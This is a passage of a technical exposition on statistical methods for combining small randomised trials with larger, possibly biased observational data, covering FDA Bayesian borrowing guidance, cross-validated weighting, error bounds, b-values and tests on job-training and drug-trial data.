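The American regulator, the FDA, accepts borrowing in principle in its non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026). It asks companies for a strong justification, including why a trial without borrowing would not be feasible. Companies have mostly proposed borrowing for children's medicines and rare diseases, where the FDA said in its announcement that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable because there are fewer patients. The FDA will consider other areas case by case.

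According to the guidance, borrowing from an earlier randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing from a non-randomised comparison or from past control patients. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infection that the agency approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. The guidance's examples of external controls include trials in brain and pancreatic cancer that add patients from earlier periods to the current control group and try to adjust for changes over time.

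Companies should fix the prior in advance and show that they did not select only favourable studies. They should also simulate what happens if the trial contradicts the outside data, including the case where the drug does nothing. For a children's trial, the FDA warns that adult results given full weight would often meet the success criteria regardless of the children's results.

Drug trials normally keep the chance of approving a useless drug on one main outcome at or below 2.5%. The FDA accepts that this standard may not suit a trial that borrows outside data, and it may agree to judge success by the posterior probability that the drug works. The conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, therefore stresses that companies using Bayesian methods must justify their priors and success criteria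 and test the design, often by simulation.

### Fitting a correction on the trial

The rules above mostly treat the bias as a single number. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, let it vary with people's characteristics. They want the effect of treatment on particular kinds of people, including kinds that the trial did not enrol. Their method has four steps:

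1. Use the observational data to estimate the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people with characteristics x. Call this ω(x). Confounding may distort it.
2. Turn each trial participant's outcome into a rough estimate of the treatment effect. For a treated person, divide the outcome by the probability of treatment. For an untreated person, divide it by the probability of no treatment and make it negative.
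3. Subtract ω(x) from each rough estimate, and fit a linear function of x to the differences.
4. Add the fitted function to ω(x) to get a corrected effect for anyone in the observational data.

In a job-training trial where each man has a 50% chance of being trained, a trained man who earns $6,000 would contribute $12,000 in step 2, and an untrained man who earns $5,000 would contribute −$10,000. The long-run average of these contributions is the treatment effect, although a single contribution is not meaningful on its own.

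The method needs the confounding to have a simple form that continues outside the trial. Suppose a trial enrols people aged 20 to 40, and the observational data overstate the effect by 2 points at age 30 and by 3 points at age 40. A straight line through those points gives an overstatement of 6 points at age 70. If the true overstatement levels off at 3, the method subtracts 3 points too many, and the trial can't reveal the mistake because it has no participants over 40. Kallus and colleagues argue that this assumption is still weaker than assuming no confounding, since the method can also fit a correction of zero.

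The method doesn't improve the estimate of the average effect in the trial's own population if the linear function includes a constant. Least squares makes the remaining differences add up to zero, so the average of the trial participants' corrected effects is exactly the trial's own estimate from step 2. A more flexible correction doesn't help either. Zhu and colleagues note that when the bias has a complicated shape, learning it uses up most of the information, and the outside data may add little precision.

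### Choosing among datasets

The experiment-selector estimator of Dang and colleagues (2025) chooses between analysing the trial alone and analysing it together with outside data. It estimates the mean squared error of each option, as variance plus squared estimated bias, and selects the option with the lower error. It repeats this over several splits of the data and averages the results, so the final estimate can mix the two analyses.

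In the blood-pressure example, the trial alone has a variance of 4 and no bias. Pooling by precision weighting has a variance of 0.8 and an estimated bias of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, for a total of about 11. A single application of the rule therefore selects the trial. In general, pooling wins when

s²t²/g² + λ²D² < s²

With λ = s²/g², this simplifies to D² < g². So for two simple averages, the rule is test-then-pool with a cutoff of 1 standard error instead of 1.96. It rejects outside data more often than the usual test does, but it relies on the same noisy gap.

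Dang and colleagues can also look for bias using an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Suppose hospital records show that people who take a cholesterol drug have fewer car accidents. The drug is unlikely to be the reason, and a better explanation is that its users are more careful. The apparent effect on accidents is then evidence of bias in the records. Imbens and Xu's check on 1975 earnings used the same logic.

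This check is more precise than comparing the two sources, because the records alone can show an effect on accidents with little noise, while the gap between the sources always includes the noise of the small trial. The check works only if the confounding affects both outcomes. If doctors give the drug to sicker patients, for example, that would distort the heart-attack figures but might not affect the accident figures.

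Other methods select individual records. They use the trial's control patients to predict each outside patient's outcome, and keep the outside patients whose actual outcomes fit the prediction. This can make a dataset useful even when only some of its records are comparable to the trial's. Zhu and colleagues caution that a trial with few controls gives a poor basis for deciding which records fit, and small trials most need outside data.

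### Using observational data only for predictions

An analyst can avoid importing confounding altogether by never averaging observational outcomes into the estimate. The observational data train a model that predicts outcomes, and the trial measures the model's average error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to a simple mean:

estimate = average prediction in a large sample + average of (outcome − prediction) in the small sample

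Suppose a model fitted to survey data on men predicts average earnings of $14,000 for a large group of men like those in the job-training trial. If the trial's untrained men earn $9,400 less on average than the model predicts for them, the corrected estimate is $14,000 − $9,400 = $4,600. A worse model would predict a different average for the large group, but the correction from the trial would offset the difference.

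Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, extend this to treatment effects. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be a model's predictions with and without treatment, W the treatment (1 or 0), and p the known probability of treatment in the trial. Each trial participant gets a score of

f₁(x) − f₀(x) + (W/p)(Y − f₁(x)) − ((1 − W)/(1 − p))(Y − f₀(x))

This is the AIPW formula that Yang and colleagues use in their simulations, with predictions that can come from the observational data. Chance decides W, so W/p averages to 1 for people of every kind, and so does (1 − W)/(1 − p). The long-run average of the score is therefore

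f₁ − f₀ + (Y(1) − f₁) − (Y(0) − f₀) = Y(1) − Y(0)

Confounding can distort f₁ and f₀, but both cancel. The one requirement is that the model's training data exclude the participants being scored.

The cancellation depends on using the same predictions on both sides. An earlier method by Shu Yang and Peng Ding runs the same simple regression in both samples and uses the difference between the results to reduce noise. If both regressions have the same flaw, the difference is zero on average. But randomisation prevents confounding only in the trial's regression. Yang and colleagues point out that the difference then contains the observational bias, and part of that bias enters the combined estimate.

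Bad predictions can still add noise. Suppose a trial has 445 people with equal odds of treatment, and a model's predictions are right on average. Raising every prediction by $10,000 leaves the average score unbiased but adds 4 × 10,000² to the variance of each person's score. That alone would give the estimate a standard error of about $950, compared with $658 in the actual job-training trial. Jung and Yang protect against this by blending the observational model with one fitted on the trial, choosing the blend that minimises the variance. Another remedy, prognostic adjustment, includes the prediction as one more characteristic in a regression on the trial data, which automatically corrects a constant error.

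The possible gain depends on how closely the predictions track outcomes in the trial. In the formula for a simple mean, a very large sample makes the noise in the first term negligible, so the estimate's variance is approximately the variance of the prediction errors divided by the number of trial participants. Beyond that point, more observational records help only to the extent that they improve the predictions. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the outcomes, the estimate is as precise as one from a trial four times the size, but if they have 95% of it, the estimate is only as precise as one from a trial about 5% larger.

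Jung and Yang derive two limits on how much observational data can improve estimates of treatment effects. Observational predictions in the score help only when the model fitted on the trial is imperfect, because a trial large enough to learn the true relationship gains nothing from outside data. They also add a second correction, which compares the average predicted effect in the observational population with the average among trial participants, to adjust for a trial that happened to enrol more people who respond well. This correction can remove only the variance that comes from differences in the effect between people, so it contributes little when the treatment works about equally for everyone.

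The second correction also requires the observational population to match the trial's. If it doesn't, the analyst has to reweight it, and wrong weights introduce bias. With the correction at half strength, reweighted predictions that are $200 too high on average would bias the estimate by $100. Jung and Yang reduce this risk by adjusting the weights until the average predicted effect is the same in both sources, in the data used to fit the weights.

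This approach can do little for the job-training trial. Yang and colleagues find that adjusting the trial estimate for the men's recorded characteristics does not reduce its standard error, which is $666 after the adjustment. In a linear model, these characteristics explain so little of the men's 1978 earnings that even knowing the relationship perfectly, from millions of survey records, would barely make the estimate more precise.

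## What mathematics can guarantee when the bias is unknown

No rule for combining the two sources beats the trial alone at every level of bias, so analysts who don't know the bias have no guarantee of an improvement. Oberst and colleagues explain why. Suppose an analyst has the average of a small random sample from a bell-shaped population and makes up a number, say 10, as a second source. This number has no random error and an unknown bias, so it is an extreme case of a precise but untrustworthy source. If a rule helped at every level of bias, anyone could improve any sample average by combining it with an invented number. Stein showed in 1956 that this is impossible for a single mean, because no estimator has a lower mean squared error than the sample average at every possible value of the target. Shrinkage rules can achieve a lower total error across several means, but only when there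 are at least three.

Estimating the bias and subtracting it doesn't get around the problem. The obvious estimate of the bias is the gap between the sources, O − A. Chen and colleagues point out that subtracting the whole gap from the observational estimate gives O − (O − A) = A, which is the trial estimate again. Any gain has to come from subtracting less than the whole gap. The data do not show how much less, because the variance of the gap, s² + t² for independent sources, includes all of the trial's own variance. (Here s and t are again the standard errors of the trial and the observational estimate.)

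### Performance curves

Every rule for combining the data must do worse than the trial alone at some levels of bias, so Oberst and colleagues suggest plotting each rule's performance. Their curve shows the rule's mean squared error, divided by that of the trial alone, at each level of true bias. A value below 1 means that the rule helps. The curve usually starts below 1 when there is no bias and crosses 1 at a point they call the bias threshold. For most rules, it then rises to a peak and falls back towards 1 as the bias becomes large enough to detect easily.

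The table gives points on five such curves for a case simple enough to calculate exactly. In this case, the observational mean has no random error, the analyst knows the trial's standard error, and cross-validation uses very many folds. The bias is in units of the trial's standard error.

| Rule | Bias 0 | Bias 1 | Bias 2 | Bias 3 | Bias 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 25.00 |
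| Soft threshold, h = 1.96 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.86 | 4.31 | 4.84 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| Cross-validation | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Squared gap in place of squared bias | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

From top to bottom, the rules gain less when there is no bias but also lose less in the worst case. The bias threshold is about 0.8 standard errors for test-then-pool, 1.2 for cross-validation and nearly 1.5 for the squared-gap rule. Oberst and colleagues, who proposed the squared-gap rule, put its threshold at about 2 standard errors when both sources are equally noisy.

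Most of the damage comes from moderate biases. A bias of half a standard error does little harm, and one of ten standard errors is so obvious that most of these rules discard the observational data. A bias of two or three standard errors can distort the estimate and still go undetected in a comparison with the trial.

A threshold in standard errors is hard to judge, so Oberst and colleagues translate one into a strength of confounding. They simulate a trial modelled on SPRINT, which compared two blood-pressure targets in 9,361 patients, and add 100,000 observational records. In these records, patients with a history of kidney disease are more likely to get the stricter target. The squared-gap rule beats the trial alone as long as kidney disease multiplies the odds of the stricter target by less than about 2.7. A heart specialist may have a view on whether confounding that strong is plausible.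 The limit on the odds multiplier falls slightly as the observational dataset grows.

### A limit on the damage

For a single mean, cross-validation can raise the mean squared error to at most four times that of the trial alone. The combined estimate is never further from the trial mean than ŝ, the trial's estimate of its standard error, so its root mean squared error is at most s + s = 2s and its mean squared error is at most 4s². Oberst and colleagues use the same reasoning for the squared-gap rule. When the variances are known and the sources are independent, that rule moves the estimate by at most s²/(2√(s² + t²)). This is never more than s/2, so the mean squared error is at most 1.5² = 2.25 times the trial's.

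Both limits hold even if an opponent sees the trial result and then chooses the most harmful observational estimate. Real bias does not depend on the trial's random error, so the worst cases in the table are milder, about 1.5 for cross-validation and 1.25 for the squared-gap rule.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit for their general method, including versions that fit a model to the observational data. If N is the number of people in the trial, then

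mean squared error ≤ C/N

for some constant C, however biased the observational data are. The proof compares the chosen weight with the option of ignoring the observational data:

1. For every λ, the cross-validation score is close to the true squared error of the combined estimate plus a constant. If the estimate is off by e, the discrepancy is at most about C/N + Ce/√N.
2. The trial alone (λ = 0) is always one of the candidates, and its squared error is of order 1/N.
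3. The chosen λ scores at least as well as λ = 0, so its own error must satisfy e² ≤ C/N + Ce/√N, with a larger C.
4. If e were many times larger than 1/√N, the left side would exceed the right. So e is at most a constant multiple of 1/√N, and e² is at most a constant multiple of 1/N.

Besides its conditions on the observational loss, the theorem limits the number of folds, which can grow with the trial but only more slowly than √N. It therefore doesn't cover making every record its own fold, although the 4s² limit for a single mean does. The constant C also depends on an assumed maximum size for the model's coefficients. This maximum also caps the bias, so C may have to be larger if the analyst has to allow for much larger biases.

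### What "order 1/N" leaves open

A limit of order 1/N on the error halves when the trial doubles in size, but it can still be well above the error of the trial alone. Suppose the trial's mean squared error is σ²/N and a combined estimate's is 1.5σ²/N. Both are of order 1/N, yet the combined estimate's error is 50% larger at every trial size, as if the analyst had discarded a third of the participants. Oberst and colleagues criticise results about rates in general for ignoring constant factors that can matter in practice. In their own simulations, Yang and colleagues find that cross-validation has 1.2 to 1.8 times the trial's error when the bias is about two standard errors.

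For any fixed bias, the loss disappears as the trial grows, because the same bias equals more standard errors. But the most harmful bias also gets smaller. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, a trial of 100 people has a standard error of 1, and cross-validation does worst when the bias is about 2.5. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.1 and the worst bias is about 0.25. The ratio at the worst bias is about 1.5 in both cases.

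### A floor for robust rules

The gains are limited as well. Yang and colleagues prove that if a rule keeps its mean squared error below c₁/N for every bias in a fixed range, then its worst-case error is at least c₂/N even when the bias is zero. This holds for any such rule, not just cross-validation, and c₂ depends on c₁ but not on the number of observational records.

Suppose hospital records indicate that a drug lowers blood pressure by 14 points, with almost no random error, and a trial of the drug has a standard error of 2. The records may be right, or they may overstate a true effect of 12. They look the same in both cases, so only the trial can distinguish them, and its results are often similar in both. A rule that nearly always gave an estimate of 14 when the records were right would also give 14 most of the time when the true effect was 12, and often when it was 11 or 10. To limit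 those mistakes, the rule has to let the trial influence the estimate, which adds noise from the trial even when the records are right.

This means that robustness sacrifices a lot of precision when the records are in fact unbiased. With 100 trial participants and a million equally informative records, simple pooling would divide the trial's variance by about 10,000. Cross-validation only cuts the mean squared error to about a third, as a trial of 300 people would.

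The floor falls quickly as the tolerated loss increases. In the proof, c₂ shrinks exponentially as c₁ grows. The soft threshold in the table shows this trade-off. Its error is only 0.01 at zero bias but is 4.84 times the trial's error at high bias.

### When the combination beats both sources

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which the cross-validated estimate of a single mean is more accurate than either source. For independent sources with bell-shaped errors and folds of equal size, they show that

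root mean squared error ≤ s√g + √(b² + (s − t)²)

where b is the bias and g depends only on the number of folds. With five folds, g is about 0.739.

The proof starts from two unbiased sources with the same standard error, s. The combined estimate then has a mean squared error of gs², where g is about 0.739, so its error is about 26% below that of either source. Equal weights would have cut the error by 50%, but the analyst doesn't know that the bias is zero and has to choose the weight from noisy data, which loses about half of that gain. The proof then adds a bias to the observational source. Moving the observational mean by one point never moves the combined estimate by more than one point, so a bias of b adds at most b to the root mean squared error. Without bias, the root mean squared error is about 0.86 standard errors, so the combined estimate remains more accurate than the trial alone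 for a bias of up to 0.14 standard errors.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not cover the case that motivates the method. The term (s − t)² grows as the standard errors move further apart, so the bound can show an improvement only if t is within about 14% of s, and a dataset of millions of records has a much smaller standard error than a small trial. In the setting of the table, where the observational mean has no random error, cross-validation is more accurate than both sources only if the bias is between about 0.9 and 1.2 trial standard errors. The observational data alone are most accurate if the bias is below that range, and the trial alone is most accurate if the bias is above it.

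### How closely an estimate can adapt

Chen and colleagues ask how well an analyst could do with some knowledge of the bias, and how much of that performance is possible without it. They start with an oracle who knows that the bias is no larger than some limit B. The oracle uses a simple rule. If B is at least as large as the trial's standard error s, use the trial alone. If B is smaller, pool the sources by precision weighting, as if there were no bias. The mean squared error in large samples is then at most

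s²t² / (s² + t²) + min(s², B²)

The first term is the variance under precision weighting. The second is the error from a bias that could be as large as B, and it never exceeds s² because the oracle can always use the trial alone. With s = 2, t = 0.1 and B = 0.5, the total is 0.26, compared with 4 for the trial alone. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Intermediate weights can still reduce the error, as the formula for the ideal weight shows, but they do not change the rate.

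An analyst who doesn't know B can come close to the oracle by using soft thresholding with a cutoff h proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the smaller sample size. If the constant of proportionality is 1, h is about 2.1 for a trial of 100 people and 3.0 for a trial of 10,000. The squared error is then at most a constant times h² times the oracle's limit, with a probability that approaches 1 as both samples grow.

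The estimate can now gain much more than a constant factor when the bias is negligible. This is consistent with the floor that Yang and colleagues prove, because their floor applies only to rules with an error of order 1/N at every bias. The rule of Chen and colleagues can have an error of order (log N)/N when the bias is large, and allowing this somewhat larger error lets it keep nearly the full benefit of pooling when the bias is small.

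### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt

A 95% confidence interval should contain the target in at least 95% of repeated studies. If the bias is unknown, an honest interval has to meet this standard for every bias the analyst cannot rule out.

A known limit on the bias makes short intervals possible. With s = 2, t = 0.1 and a bias of at most 0.5, an analyst can pool the sources, compute the usual 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors of the pooled estimate), and widen it by 0.5 on each side. This gives an interval of about ±0.7, compared with ±3.9 for the trial alone.

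Trying to learn the limit from the data fails. In the drug example, the records show a drop of 14 points with practically no random error, and the trial has a standard error of 2. Suppose an analyst reports a short interval, 13.5 to 14.5, whenever the trial result is within 1.96 standard errors of 14, and the trial's own interval otherwise. If the records are unbiased, the analyst reports the short interval in 95% of studies, and it always contains the truth. Now suppose the records overstate the effect by 2 points, so the truth is 12. The trial result is still close enough to 14 in about 83% of studies, and the short interval misses the truth in all of them, so the analyst's interval is right at most 17% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

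The same mistake does much less harm to a point estimate. Reporting 14 when the truth is 12 gives a squared error of 4, equal to the trial's own mean squared error. A bias that the trial can't detect is at most a few trial standard errors, so it can increase the mean squared error only by a limited factor. But the same bias can easily be several times the width of a short interval, which then misses the true value almost every time.

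Chen and colleagues prove that no cleverer method avoids this. If an interval has to be honest for every bias up to B, its expected length in the worst case is at least a constant times

st / √(s² + t²) + min(s, B)

even if the true bias is zero. The formula contains the largest bias that the analyst must allow for, not the bias that is actually present. An analyst who cannot rule out a bias of one trial standard error can therefore shorten the trial's interval by at most a constant factor, however many records there are. Someone who knew that the bias was negligible could use a far shorter interval. The gap between the two can be as large as the square root of the ratio of the sample sizes, so with 100 observational records for every trial participant, the honest interval could be about ten times longer.

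A combined estimate can therefore be closer to the truth on average without supporting a much shorter interval. In the table, cross-validation at zero bias reduces the root mean squared error to 58% of the trial's, but an analyst who does not know that the bias is zero cannot shorten the interval to match. Resampling does not remove this limit. Yang and colleagues report bootstrapped standard deviations, calculated by repeating the analysis on resampled data, but these measure only how much the estimate varies and miss any shift in its average caused by bias.

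One safe option is to report the combined estimate with the trial's interval. For a single mean, the cross-validated estimate always falls inside that interval.

### Reporting how much bias a conclusion survives

Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, accept that they cannot get a single short interval and calculate a series of intervals instead. Each interval keeps its stated coverage as long as the bias is no larger than a given limit, measured in standard errors of the trial estimate. The intervals widen as the limit rises. The b-value is the limit at which the interval first includes zero and the data no longer show an effect.

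Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points, with a standard error of 2. The trial's 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so the drug may do nothing. Hospital records give 4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Precision weighting gives the records 94% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 3.94 with a standard error of 0.49. If the records are biased by at most r trial standard errors, which is 2r points, the combined estimate is biased by at most 0.94 × 2r points. Unless r is very small, the combined interval extends on each side by this amount plus 1.64 standard errors of the combined estimate. The multiplier is 1.64, not 1.96, because a large bias pushes the estimate in one direction, so nearly all the misses are on one side.

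| Largest bias allowed, in trial standard errors | In points | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 to 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.3 to 7.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.6 to 8.5 |

The b-value is about 1.7, the value of r at which the interval reaches zero. So the conclusion that the drug lowers blood pressure holds for any bias in the records of up to about 3.3 points. The interval does not support that conclusion if the records could be off by 4 points.

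Lin and colleagues use precision weighting only as an introduction, because its interval grows without limit as the allowed bias increases. They recommend soft thresholding, which in this example also gives a b-value of about 1.7. Its interval stops growing at about ±7.1 points, which is still much wider than the trial's ±3.9. Soft thresholding is also easier to work with than test-then-pool, because its coverage falls steadily as the bias grows, so the analyst only has to check the largest bias allowed. With test-then-pool, the analyst has to search for the worst coverage, which can occur at a smaller bias.

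A study has no b-value if the combined result fails to show an effect even when the analyst assumes no bias, or if it shows one however large the bias could be. Comparing b-values across studies can also mislead readers, because the unit depends on the size of the trial. A b-value of 1.7 means 3.3 points in this trial, but it would mean about a third of a point in a trial with a hundred times as many patients. Converting the b-value back into points avoids this problem.

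The reader still has to judge how large the bias could be, using evidence from outside the two estimates. Past comparisons between similar records and trials could help, as could a check on an outcome that the drug cannot affect. The limit cannot be based on the gap between the two estimates. If an analyst allowed for only a small bias whenever the gap was small, the interval would again adapt to the data, and by the theorem of Chen and colleagues such an interval cannot be both honest and much shorter than the trial's.

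## Tests on simulated data and on real trials

Whether cross-validation helps depends on how large the bias is compared with the trial's standard error. Researchers know the true effect in a simulation, so they can measure the gain or loss at each level of bias, even for regression models too complicated for exact formulas. But they also choose the bias, so to learn how large it tends to be in practice, they have to compare real trials with observational studies of the same treatment.

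### Simulations with a known effect

In the December 2026 revision of their paper, Yang and colleagues test cross-validation on many kinds of simulated data. The simplest have no covariates, and the observational mean is off by a constant. In a heavy-tailed version, the bias is random and occasionally extreme. Other designs add five covariates. In one of these, the size of the bias varies from person to person depending on their covariates. In others, the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the observational data lack two covariates that influence who gets treated, or an unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome.

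Two more sets of designs start from real trials, the Infant Health and Development Program (747 children) and a Tennessee class-size experiment (3,730 kindergarten pupils). Yang and colleagues keep the children's real characteristics and generate new outcomes from a model fitted to the trial, so they know the true effect. In one version, a fifth of the children keep their randomised treatment and serve as the small trial. The rest become observational data, in which a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome. In another, the observational data leave out the characteristics that best predict the outcome.

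The paper compares cross-validation with eight other estimators. One uses only the trial and another only the observational data. Three depend on the gap between the two sources: test-then-pool, the soft threshold with a cutoff of 1.96, and the adaptive soft threshold. The other three are precision weighting, the estimator of Shu Yang and Peng Ding, and a single regression on all the records with an indicator for their source.

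Cross-validation lowers the mean squared error by 10% to 35% compared with the trial alone when the bias is about 0.8 trial standard errors. The two errors are about equal at a bias of 1.2. At a bias of about 2, cross-validation has 1.2 to 1.8 times the trial's error. The exact calculation for a single mean gave similar ratios, 0.86 at a bias of 1 and 1.45 at a bias of 2, so covariates and irregular biases do not change the results much.

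These results are averages over thousands of runs, but an analyst has only one study. In one of the designs with covariates, the cross-validation estimate was at least as close to the truth as the trial-only estimate in 81% of runs when the bias was 0.2 standard errors, 69% when it was 0.6 and 57% when it was 1.0. So even when the observational data are almost unbiased, the trial alone would be more accurate in about one study in five.

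The simulations also confirm that the tolerable bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the trial's standard error. Cross-validation improves on using the trial alone up to a bias of about 0.5, in the units of the outcome, when the trial has 50 people, but only up to about 0.1 when it has 1,000.

### Where other rules do better

Cross-validation has the smaller bias in 93% of the comparisons with other estimators, but its results on mean squared error are more mixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive soft threshold has a smaller mean squared error, as its inventors intended. They also find that cross-validation matches or beats the other combination rules at a bias of about 1.2, and usually beats them at about 2, so the adaptive rule's advantage must come mainly from cases with little bias. Test-then-pool does worst at the middle level of bias, where the test detects the bias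 in some runs and misses it in others.

The estimator of Shu Yang and Peng Ding has a mean squared error 1.4 to 4.4 times smaller than that of cross-validation in the designs that meet its main assumption. In these designs, both samples come from one population with the same treatment process, and differ only in which covariates were recorded. A randomised trial and a survey do not normally meet this assumption.

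The simulations by Oberst and colleagues provide an independent test of the capped rule of Rosenman and colleagues, which is the same as cross-validation with very many folds when the sources are independent. They cover several hundred combinations of sample size, the two variances and the correlation between the sources, with 10,000 repetitions of each. In every setting, Oberst and colleagues' own squared-gap rule tolerates more bias than the capped rule before it does worse than the trial alone. No rival rule beats the squared-gap rule in both its best case and its worst case.

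In most of Yang and colleagues' designs, the observational sample is only two to ten times as large as the trial. Chen and colleagues simulate a trial of about 250 people with observational data on 10,000 to 100,000, and test only their own soft threshold. With 10,000 observational records and no confounding, its mean squared error is almost 90% lower than the trial's, a much larger reduction than cross-validation can achieve for a single mean. With strong confounding, its error is 2.3 times the trial's. Raising the cutoff from about 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors increases the gain without confounding, but also raises the error under strong confounding to about three times the trial's.

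### Rare large errors in small trials

Cross-validation should make very large biases harmless by rejecting the observational data, and with 1,000 people in the trial it does so every time. With 50 people in the trial, 500 observational records and a bias of 200, against a true effect of 0.5, it occasionally fails. λ exceeded 0.1 in only a handful of 5,000 runs, but the errors in those runs were large enough to make the average error worse than that of the trial alone.

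In the linear version, even a small λ can cause a large error when the observational data are badly biased. A fifth of the people in the simulated observational data get the treatment, so a λ of 0.1 gives those data a share of about 0.017 in the final estimate. With a bias of 200, that moves the estimate by 3.5, about ten times the trial's standard error. A λ of 0.5 would move it by almost 28. One such run in 5,000 would add about 0.15 to the mean squared error, which is roughly 0.1 for the trial alone.

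Yang and colleagues do not explain why λ is ever above zero in these runs, but a likely cause is the way they estimate the effect within each fold. Each fold contains only ten people, and the AIPW procedure fits an outcome model with at least six coefficients to five of them, so the estimate for a fold can be very inaccurate. The errors of the five held-out estimates would cancel with a plain difference in means and balanced folds, but they need not cancel here. If one fold's estimate is about 17 too high, the five are 3.5 too high on average, and cross-validation gives the observational data just enough weight to raise the combined estimate by about 3.5.

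Using a plain difference in means within each fold would probably remove most of these errors. An analyst who compared the two estimates before combining them would also notice that they differ by several hundred standard errors and leave the observational data out.

### The job-training data

LaLonde concluded in 1986 that the methods of the time could not reliably reproduce the job-training trial's result from surveys alone. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, arguing that these earnings help make the groups comparable. Yang and colleagues use this subset of 445 men. The untrained men in their observational data come from either the Current Population Survey (CPS), the large survey in the earlier examples, or the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID).

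The table gives the estimated effect of training on 1978 earnings, with the average λ in brackets.

| Characteristics in the regression | Trial alone | PSID alone | Trial and PSID | CPS alone | Trial and CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,794 | −$15,205 | $1,761 (0.0) | −$8,498 | $1,740 (0.3) |
| 1975 earnings | $1,750 | −$582 | $1,511 (0.6) | −$78 | $1,465 (0.9) |
| All recorded | $1,671 | $4 | $1,282 (0.8) | $1,066 | $1,162 (1.0) |

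As the regression includes more characteristics, the survey estimates move closer to the trial estimate and λ rises. In this version λ weights the losses, not the estimates, so it overstates the surveys' influence. With all characteristics included, the estimates imply that when each survey is combined separately with the trial, PSID has a weight of about 23% and CPS about 84%.

Choosing more comparable men by hand has a similar effect. With no characteristics in the regression, the full PSID sample gets a λ of almost zero. Restricting the sample to men who were out of work both in 1975 and when surveyed in 1976 changes the survey's estimate from −$15,205 to $1,070 and raises λ to 0.9.

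Cross-validation also protects against a badly chosen regression. Yang and colleagues try eight sets of characteristics. With CPS alone, the estimates range from −$8,498 to $1,167, but the combined estimates range only from $1,162 to $1,740. Including 1974 earnings, as Dehejia and Wahba recommended, helps a great deal in some of these regressions and not at all in others, so an analyst without the trial would have had little basis for choosing among them.

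The evidence that the combined estimates are more accurate than the trial's is much weaker. Yang and colleagues call their estimates more reliable than those from the surveys alone in all 48 configurations, apparently because they are closer to the trial's. This result was certain in advance, because a weighted average of two numbers always lies between them. Any gain in precision is also small. With all characteristics, adding CPS to the trial lowers the bootstrapped standard deviation from $666 to $628, while adding PSID raises it to $708. Part of this variation comes from the random split into folds, and changing the split alone moves the PSID result by about $270.

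### What a weight near 1 means

When the regression includes all characteristics, cross-validation gives CPS a λ close to 1. Yang and colleagues take a high λ as a sign that the observational data are valuable. A high λ could equally mean that the trial is too noisy to reveal the bias.

The CPS estimate differs from the trial's by $605, which is less than the trial's standard error of $666. For a single mean, the observational source gets full weight whenever the gap is smaller than about one standard error. In this trial, any estimate between roughly $1,000 and $2,340 would get full weight, even a guess. When the regression includes only 1975 earnings, the same formula predicts shares of 0.10 for PSID and 0.16 for CPS, and the published estimates imply almost exactly those shares. The weight therefore depends on the gap and the trial's noise, so an analyst can't treat it as a separate measure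 of the survey's quality.

Yang and colleagues also built semi-synthetic versions of the job-training data, in which they know the true effect. They fitted linear models to the trial and survey data and drew new random errors so that the simulated trial is unbiased. In the version with CPS and all characteristics, the survey's true bias is −$575, about a third of the effect of training. The average λ is still 0.9.

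The high weight was justified here because the combined estimate has a root mean squared error of $617, compared with $647 for the trial. This is the only one of the six configurations in which combining the sources helped. The table gives each survey's bias in trial standard errors and compares the mean squared errors.

| Survey and characteristics | Bias of the survey estimate, in trial standard errors | MSE of the combination, divided by the trial's |
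|---|---|---|
| CPS, all | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| PSID, all | 2.6 | 1.29 |
| CPS, 1975 earnings | 2.8 | 1.41 |
| PSID, 1975 earnings | 3.6 | 1.34 |
| CPS, none | 16 | 1.02 |
| PSID, none | 26 | 1.01 |

The pattern follows the performance curve for a single mean, with a small gain when the bias is below one standard error, the largest losses when it is around three, and almost no effect when it is obvious. λ gives little indication of whether the combination helps. The average λ for CPS is 0.8 when the combination raises the mean squared error by 41%, and 0.9 when it lowers the error by 9%.

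These simulations take the trial's estimate as the truth, so the simulated bias is about the same as the observed gap. The true bias of the CPS estimate might be close to zero, in which case combining the sources helps more than the simulations suggest, or it might be well over $1,000.

### How often observational studies match trials

The job-training data are a single case, and they became famous through LaLonde's paper because the surveys did so badly. In medicine, the RCT DUPLICATE programme has systematically compared observational results with trial results. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the programme's results for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers searched American insurance claims for patients who would have qualified and had started one of the drugs being compared. They matched the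 two groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered the protocol before comparing outcomes.

LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, found a hazard ratio of 0.87, meaning that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred at 87% of the rate in the comparison group. In the claims data, the ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after, so matching removed most of the difference between the claims data and the trial.

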